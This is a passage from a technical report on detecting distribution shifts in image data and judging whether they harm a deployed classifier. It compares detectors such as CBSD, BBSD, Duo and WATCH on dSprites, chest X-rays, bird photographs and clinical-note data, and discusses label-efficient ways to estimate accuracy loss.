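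The split between task-related and other shifts is the same as on dSprites. The chest X-rays are stronger evidence than dSprites in one respect, because nobody had arranged them in a balanced grid. Soft outputs also failed to detect the gender shift, although the classifier's confidence could in principle have revealed it.

CBSD needed a label for every factor, whereas the self-supervised encoders needed no labels for gender or scanner. In some tests, an encoder trained only on ordinary photographs did better than one trained on medical images. Encoders trained to classify were less sensitive, and in one of the X-ray datasets they missed a fall in the share of women from 44 to 25 percent, even with large batches. Detecting shifts in factors outside the task may therefore require general features, but not necessarily factor labels.

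Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two approaches in a detector called Duo. For a classifier with C classes, Duo runs C Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's outputs and one MMD test on the features, with a Bonferroni correction across all C + 1 tests. Pneumonia classification has two classes, so Duo runs three tests with a threshold of 1.7 percent each. With 1,000 images, Duo detected more than 80 percent of nearly every kind of shift. The false alarm rate stayed close to 5 percent, except on the mammograms, where it was slightly higher.

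The same idea could help CBSD detect shifts in unlisted factors and would require only slightly larger samples. Adding one feature test to the five tests on dSprites would lower each test's threshold from 1 percent to 0.83 percent. By the earlier chi-squared calculation, detecting the removal of half of the largest objects would then take about 720 images in each sample instead of 700.

Duo cannot identify which factor changed, but a further step can distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images. This step estimates the new share of each diagnosis from the classifier's outputs and resamples the source images to match. If the feature test no longer finds a difference, only the prevalence has changed. If a difference remains, the images have changed too, and the output test helps determine whether prevalence also shifted. With 1,000 images, this procedure correctly identified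 95 percent of shifts in prevalence alone and 85 percent of shifts in both prevalence and images.

It did not distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded attributes such as age and gender, but warn that this reveals only shifts in those attributes. A hospital that relied on such records alone would have the same problem with unlisted factors as CBSD.

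Their shifts also isolated individual factors less well than those on dSprites. Selecting more women may also change the distribution of ages or illnesses. In RETINA, changing the mix of original datasets changes the country, the camera and the image quality together. The study shows which detectors respond to realistic changes, but not exactly which visual difference caused each alarm.

### Graded shifts in everyday photographs

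*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces IS-OOD, a benchmark of photographs in which the strength of a shift increases in steps, as it can on dSprites. The source data is ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the test images come from the much larger ImageNet-21K.

One study split each image's CLIP embedding into two halves, one for what the image shows and one for its style. It then measured each half's distance from similar source images and divided each distance into eight levels, which gave 64 groups. CLIP therefore replaces the known factors, and its errors affect the levels.

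The photographs did not fill the 64 groups evenly. Among images at the highest level of style change, 38,703 were also at the highest level of content change, but none were at the lowest. To fill the gaps, Long and colleagues generated a second set, Syn-IS, with 5,000 images in each group and styles ranging from realistic photographs to paper cut-outs.

Of eight methods tested for deciding whether a single image is unusual, most became much better as the content became less familiar, both in photographs and in generated images. But for six of the eight, a stronger change in style had opposite effects in photographs and generated images.

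One method measures how far an image's features are from the average of each class. Its score for separating source from test images fell by 2.0 points per level of style in the photographs but rose by 2.9 points per level in the generated images. Long and colleagues suggest that mild changes in style make the content harder to recognise, whereas extreme styles look unusual in themselves. They also suspect that the generator leaves traces a network can recognise.

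A trend in one set of artificial images may therefore not continue in photographs, or even in stronger versions of the same change. This is a reason for caution about the results from the noise and image edits on dSprites and 3dshapes, and from the generated birds. The evidence does not directly test the batch detectors, because detecting an unusual image is a different problem from detecting a shifted batch. Mixing images from one of the 64 groups into ordinary ImageNet-1K batches in known proportions would test them directly.

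### When nobody knows what will change

Unlike a tester, an operator has to choose what to monitor before knowing what will change. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A monitor for yellow bills detects a change in them quickly but may miss everything else, while a more general monitor responds to more kinds of change but takes longer to detect them.

Their solution is a monitor that learns what to look for while it runs. For each new image, it takes three steps:

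1. It uses the earlier images to guess when a change may have happened, and trains a small classifier to separate the images before that point from those after it.
2. It compares the classifier's score for the new image with the average score for 30 images from before monitoring began.
3. It increases its evidence for a change if the new score is higher, and decreases it if the score is lower.

The monitor fixes the classifier before it receives each new image, so it can change which differences it tests for without raising the risk of a false alarm.

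Zhou and colleagues tested this on photographs of seabirds from the Caltech-UCSD set. In one experiment, the share of birds with a yellow bill rose from 17 to 64 percent. In another, the share with a white crown rose from 30 to 95 percent. Each stream had 50 images before the change and 300 after it. The paper gives the detection delays only as curves, but it describes their order:

| Monitor | What it uses | Yellow bills | White crowns |
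|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Language-model questions and embeddings together | Fastest | Fastest |
| Language-model concepts | Yes-or-no questions proposed by gpt-4.1-mini | Second | Second |
| Learned embeddings | CLIP embeddings | Next group | Close to the fastest |
| Learned sparse features | Output of a sparse autoencoder | Next group | Close to the fastest |
| Fixed, with the correct description | Similarity to a phrase such as "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill" | Next group | Much slower |
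| Other fixed monitors | Distance from the average image, or an unrelated description | Slower | Much slower |

Even when given the correct change in advance, a fixed monitor was not the fastest. A short phrase may poorly capture how a feature appears in CLIP's embeddings, which fits CLIP's weak results on the altered birds. The language-model monitor instead used questions such as whether the image shows a bird with a yellow beak. For the white crowns, it sometimes used the opposite question, whether the bird has a dark head or crown, which detects the same change.

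This monitor is the closest to a version of CBSD for photographs. Like CBSD, it gives the operator named features, but it does not need a complete list of them or labelled training images. The main idea behind CBSD, that named features can help detect a narrow change, therefore seems to carry over, and the fixed list does not appear to be essential.

The bird shifts were very large, though. If a monitor could identify the feature perfectly, a chi-squared test would need about 17 images in each sample to detect the yellow bills in 80 percent of runs, and about 9 for the white crowns. Detecting the removal of half of the largest dSprites objects takes about 500. The experiments do not show whether language-model questions would also work better for such a small change. Selecting yellow bills also changes the mix of species, so the embedding monitors may have responded to other features of the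 same birds.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker for the two fastest monitors, the language-model monitor and the ensemble. Zhou and colleagues ran the embedding and sparse-feature monitors on 100 streams without a change and found that false alarms were controlled as intended. They did not run the two fastest monitors on such streams, relying instead on the fact that these use the same procedure once the questions are chosen.

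The detectors ranked differently by speed in a real deployment. Zhou and colleagues monitored how doctors edited AI-written clinical notes before and after the vendor updated the AI system. The ensemble and the learned embeddings detected the change fastest, ahead of the language-model questions alone. The update had changed the structure and length of the notes, and such a broad change was easier to detect in the embeddings.

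The questions still helped explain what had happened. They showed that doctors had less unnecessary material to remove, which matched the doctors' own reports. The staff who ran the system found this more helpful than an alarm without an explanation.

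## Whether a detected shift harms the model

The update to the AI-written clinical notes set off the monitors, even though it left doctors with less unnecessary material to remove. Such an alarm is useful if the operator wants to know about any change in the data, but not if they only want to know about changes that make the deployed model less accurate. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than a tolerance the operator has set, and benign otherwise. The detection rates on dSprites and 3dshapes measure only how well detectors identify change.

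### Opposite verdicts on dSprites

Wijaya and colleagues' shape classifier was 100 percent accurate on held-out dSprites images. If large objects become rare, it still recognises every shape, so the shift costs it nothing. CBSD raises an alarm and BBSDh does not, and each is right for one purpose:

| Purpose | CBSD's alarm | BBSDh's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice any change | Correct | A miss |
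| Notice a loss of accuracy | Needless | Correct |

This follows from the mixture formula. Let a_v be the classifier's accuracy on images with the factor value v, and let the shares of the values change from w_v to w′_v. The accuracy then changes by

Σ_v (w′_v − w_v) a_v

If the classifier is equally accurate for every value of the factor, its overall accuracy doesn't change, however large the shift. Otherwise, the change is at most the total variation distance, which is 7.6 percentage points when half of the largest objects are missing.

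The 100 percent accuracy was measured on a finite test set, but this leaves little uncertainty. If the classifier made no errors on 15,000 test images, its true error rate is very probably below 0.02 percent. Even if all its errors were at one scale and the target contained only that scale, it would still be about 99.9 percent accurate.

BBSDh does not reliably detect harm. It raises an alarm when squares become rare, even though this doesn't reduce a perfect shape classifier's accuracy. It can also miss a serious loss of accuracy. For example, a camera fault might make the classifier mistake a tenth of squares for ellipses, a tenth of ellipses for hearts and a tenth of hearts for squares. Accuracy would fall to 90 percent, but the classifier would still predict each shape a third of the time, so BBSDh would have no change to detect.

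### Reasons to report a benign shift

A benign shift can be an early warning. If large objects have disappeared because someone moved the camera, the next move might leave objects outside the frame. An operator who learns about the first move can fix the camera before the model fails.

The operator may also need to know about the shift when collecting data. Images from a period without large objects would make a poor training set for the next version of the model, even though the current version handles them perfectly.

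Other people may use the same images for other purposes. A change in patients' posture might not affect a pneumonia classifier but could distort heart-size measurements from the same X-rays. Similarly, CBSD's alarm about scale is unnecessary for the shape classifier but essential for a model that estimates scale.

People learn to ignore a detector that often reports harmless changes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of these shifts are benign. An operator could log every detected shift and alert staff only when there is also evidence of harm.

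### When factor shifts lower accuracy

After a knockout on dSprites, the target contains only the kinds of images the classifier was trained on. The risk of harm is greater when the target contains factor values or combinations that were missing from the training data.

Schott and colleagues tested how shifts affect more than 2,000 models of 17 kinds, which had to predict every factor. They made about 30 percent of each dataset available for training. In one dSprites split, they withheld the two largest scales and the last 7 of the 32 positions in each direction. In another, they withheld values between familiar ones, such as the second and fifth scales. In a third, they withheld only combinations of factor values.

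The table gives the R² scores of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained from scratch. The dSprites images include only rotations below 90 degrees, which avoids ambiguous labels.

| Dataset | Random split | New combinations | New values between familiar ones | New values beyond the familiar range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 100% | 81% | 99% | 69% |
| 3dshapes | 100% | 100% | 99% | 63% |
| MPI3D photographs | 100% | 26% | 29% | 22% |

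The harm from a shift also depends on the choice of network. On new combinations in dSprites, a simple convolutional network scored 53 percent, while a DenseNet, which has more connections between its layers, scored 98 percent.

These scores would exaggerate the harm to a shape classifier. Schott and colleagues never withheld a shape, because shapes have no natural order. When only one factor had a new value, the networks made most of their errors on that factor and usually still predicted the others well. A classifier that has never seen the largest scale may therefore still recognise a large heart.

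The same errors could affect CBSD. When a value was outside the training range, the networks tended to predict one closer to the training average. CBSD might then count large objects outside that range as medium-sized. It could still detect that the frequencies had changed, but it would mislead the operator about the objects' size.

Wiles and colleagues used a single task label, which is closer to how a deployed classifier works. They coloured the dSprites shapes red, green or blue and trained models to predict shape. Blue was rare in some training sets and absent from others. In a third kind of training set, each shape had its own colour, apart from a few images in which colour and shape were independent. All colours and shapes were equally common in the test images. The 3dshapes experiments were similar, but only two of the ten object hues were common in training. Across the whole study,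 they compared 19 methods on six datasets and trained more than 85,000 models.

Swapping the two factors gave the clearest result. Every method predicted colour almost perfectly when one shape was missing from training, but this did not hold for predicting shape when one colour was missing. A new value of a factor can therefore be harmless for one task and harmful for another, even on the same simple drawings. The paper plots its accuracies, so the size of the losses is harder to compare than the ranking of the methods.

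No method was best in every case. Networks pretrained on ImageNet did best when some values were rare. When shape and colour were correlated, the best method was to train a second network to recolour the images, which weakens the correlation. At least one image had to break the correlation, because otherwise the label could have meant either shape or colour.

A changed correlation can greatly harm a model without being detected. In An and colleagues' 3dshapes example, 80 percent of cubes are yellow and 80 percent of cylinders are red before the shift, and these proportions reverse afterwards. A classifier that has learned to call every yellow object a cube is 80 percent accurate before the shift and 20 percent accurate after it. Neither BBSDh nor CBSDh detects this shift. BBSDh misses it because half of the objects are yellow both before and after, so the classifier predicts "cube" half of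 the time in both cases.

The studies by Schott and colleagues and by Wiles and colleagues date from 2021, but newer networks still had the same problem in late 2025. Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models, including recent convolutional networks and vision transformers. Almost all were perfect on familiar combinations, but none generalized properly to new factor values.

The scoring helps explain the failure on new values, because an answer counted as correct only if every task-relevant factor was right. A classifier trained without examples of the largest scale has not learned to predict that category, so it fails even if it identifies the shape and position correctly.

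On dSprites and 3dshapes, most models were close to 100 percent accurate on new combinations of factor values when each test image shared at least two values with some training image. Accuracy fell when some images shared only one. Using a separate network for each factor improved accuracy but made the model several times larger. A smaller design separates only the first layer and shares most of the rest. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple three-dimensional scenes, this design raised accuracy from 25 to 54 percent and added at most 16 percent to the model's size.

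Pretraining generally made models worse in this study, but it helped on the synthetic datasets in Wiles and colleagues' experiments. The two studies withheld different things and scored different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Even so, an operator can't assume that pretraining protects a model from a particular shift.

### Checking a few images by hand

New values can also be harmless in photographs. Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, which contains pictures of 100 objects from all sides, with angles from 0 to 175 degrees as the source and 180 to 355 degrees as the target. Their detectors found this shift and correctly found none when the angles were shuffled. Yet the classifier, which identified the object, was no less accurate on the new angles. This fits the results on synthetic images, because the new values were for the viewing angle, not the task label.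 Many objects probably also look similar from opposite sides.

The same study proposes a way to distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones with few labels:

1. Train a source-versus-target classifier.
2. Select the images that it most confidently assigns to the target.
3. Ask a person to label them, and compare these labels with the deployed model's predictions.
4. Treat the shift as harmful if the model's accuracy on these images is too low.

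The method classified a moderate rotation, translation and zoom of MNIST digits as harmful, and the shift in MNIST's original split as harmless. Rabanser and colleagues report that it needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000.

Checking the model's accuracy on the most unusual images makes a drop easier to detect, but can exaggerate its size. Suppose a tenth of the images are noisy, and the model classifies half of those correctly and 99 percent of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 94 percent, but the estimate would be about 50 percent if the check used mainly noisy images. A random sample of 50 images would give the correct accuracy on average, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

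The check can also select the wrong images. If a 3dshapes batch has many red walls and a few blurred objects, the source-versus-target classifier may rely mostly on wall colour. Labelling the selected images would then show that red walls are harmless but leave the effect of the blur untested.

### Why unlabelled images leave the question open

Labelling even a few images takes time, but without further assumptions, an operator cannot judge harm from the images and predictions alone. Suppose a shape classifier starts to predict "heart" for 60 percent of images instead of 33 percent. Hearts may have become more common, in which case the predictions may all be correct. Or the classifier may be misclassifying unusually large ellipses as hearts. The predictions are the same in both cases. A person could tell the cases apart by looking at the images, but this amounts to labelling them.

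If fashion changes, many of the clothing app's answers can become wrong while the photographs stay the same, so even the photographs may not be enough to tell whether the model's accuracy has dropped.

An operator without labels for the target images can still estimate the model's error on them by measuring its errors on labelled source images, reweighted to match the target. This assumes that the correct label for each image has not changed and that the target contains only kinds of image that also occur in the source. The method works for a knockout on dSprites but not for a new scale, because the source contains no images at that scale.

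Another approach is to estimate accuracy on the target data from the model's average confidence. This works if confidence matches accuracy, so that predictions with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. But the two may no longer match after the shift, and checking this requires labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) criticises monitors that don't use labels for relying on such assumptions, which are difficult to validate.

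### Ignoring changes that the model can handle

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, present a monitor that adapts to mild shifts and raises an alarm when it cannot. It assumes that the correct label becomes known for each new example. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It measures how far the model's prediction is from the correct label.
2. It compares this error with the errors on earlier labelled examples. The share of larger errors is the p-value, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
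3. It keeps a running score, which grows if the p-values are too often low or too often high. An alarm when the score reaches 100 times its starting value keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent.
4. A second monitor tests only the inputs. If it finds a change, the main monitor starts to give earlier examples more weight if similar inputs have become more common, and less if they have become rarer.

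The weights estimate q(x)/p(x), the ratio of an input's frequency in the target to its frequency in the source. They come from a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart. If the weights are accurate and the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the p-values remain evenly spread and the monitor raises no alarm.

The combination of alarms also suggests a cause. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the correct labels have probably changed, which is concept drift. If both do and the weights don't solve the problem, the new inputs are probably too unlike the old ones.

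One experiment used data from the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey. The model gave each person a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. After 500 of the 3,000 test examples, the mix of people changed. The ranges remained reliable, and without adaptation they contained the true value more often than before. An ordinary monitor still raised an alarm, but WATCH adapted to the change and did not raise one.

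In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, WATCH did not react to a slight change in brightness that set off the ordinary monitor. It reacted to a moderate change without raising an alarm. It raised an alarm when the change was severe and affected 70 percent of the images.

Adapting barely slowed WATCH's detection of real problems. When the relation between inputs and labels changed in the survey data, WATCH needed 116 examples on average to detect the change, and the ordinary monitor needed 115. An earlier method that tracked errors directly, with the same limit on false alarms, needed 537.

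An alarm from WATCH means that reweighting the old data no longer explains the new errors. This is often a sign of harm, but WATCH still does not measure harm directly. A change that makes the errors smaller can also raise its score, and it has no setting for how much accuracy the operator is willing to lose.

### Estimating the loss from a few labels

Zhang and colleagues define harm directly. Let R₀ be the model's average loss on the source, such as its error rate, and let R̄_t be its average loss over the first t periods after deployment. The shift is harmful once

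R̄_t > R₀ + ε

where ε is the tolerance. If the original error rate is 3 percent and ε is 5 percentage points, the monitor should raise an alarm when the average error rate exceeds 8 percent.

In each period, people label a small random sample of the data, and another model labels the rest. The monitor then corrects for that model's mistakes. In its basic form, the estimate is

error rate according to the model's labels on the large sample + true error rate on the small sample − error rate according to the model's labels on the small sample

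For example, suppose the error rate on 1,000 images is 8 percent when calculated from the labelling model's answers. On another 100 images, the same calculation gives 9 percent, but the true rate, based on human labels, is 6 percent. The estimate is 8 + 6 − 9 = 5 percent.

The correction makes the estimate right on average, however bad the labelling model is. A good model reduces random variation, so the monitor can detect harm sooner with the same number of human labels. A bad model can increase the variation, so the monitor adjusts how much it relies on the model. Using the deployed classifier to label its own images would not help if the loss is the error rate, because its labels would always agree with its predictions.

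To limit false alarms, the monitor calculates an upper bound for R₀ and a lower bound for R̄_t that holds in all periods at once. It raises an alarm only when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than ε. The operator chooses the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and the guarantee requires no assumption about how the data shift.

The main weakness is averaging the error rate over all periods since deployment. Suppose the model works normally for 100 days, and then its error rate rises by 10 percentage points. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average does not cross the limit for another 100 days, even if every image has a correct label. An operator who needs a faster response would have to restart the average regularly or use only recent periods, and adjust the guarantee to match.

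Any filter that suppresses alarms for harmless shifts may also hide harmful ones. Suppose a filter lowers the share of harmless shifts that cause an alarm from 50 to 20 percent, but also lowers the share of harmful shifts detected from 80 to 70 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful shifts are. If 10 of 100 shifts are harmful, needless alarms fall from 45 to 18, and the detector finds 7 harmful shifts instead of 8. The share of alarms that are for harmful shifts rises from 15 to 28 percent. If most shifts are harmful, the additional misses matter more.

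### Scoring alarms against the exact loss

dSprites and 3dshapes would be well suited to testing such detectors, because the tester has the correct label for every image in the grid. The tester can run the classifier on all 737,280 dSprites images once and record its accuracy for every combination of factor values. The accuracy after any factor shift is then a weighted average of these figures, so the tester knows the exact loss and not just an estimate from one batch.

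A knockout can harm the classifier only if the classifier makes some errors. Suppose it is 80 percent accurate on the smallest objects and 99 percent accurate at the other five scales, which is 95.8 percent overall. The table, calculated for this report, covers three shifts of the same size and assumes that the detector identifies every scale correctly. The last column shows how many images each sample must contain for a single chi-squared test on scale to detect the shift in 80 percent of runs.

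| Shift | Total variation distance | Change in accuracy | Images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the largest objects removed | 7.6% | −0.3 points | 500 |
| Half of the smallest objects removed | 7.6% | +1.4 points | 500 |
| Smallest objects increased from 16.7 to 24.2% of the total | 7.6% | −1.4 points | 730 |

With a tolerance of 1 point, only the last shift is harmful, and it is the hardest of the three to detect. Detecting the other two would improve a detector's score on a benchmark for change, but a benchmark for harm would count those alarms as needless. The benchmark for harm would report how often the detector raises an alarm on harmful shifts, on benign shifts, and when there is no shift. Plotting the alarm rate against the exact loss would also show whether alarms become more frequent as the harm increases.

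A tester could also give two classifiers the same images. Under An and colleagues' reversed correlation, a classifier that recognises shape loses no accuracy, while one that relies on hue loses 60 points. CBSD never uses the deployed classifier, so its result would be the same for both. A detector needs information about how the deployed model makes its predictions, or some correct labels from the target, to tell the two cases apart.
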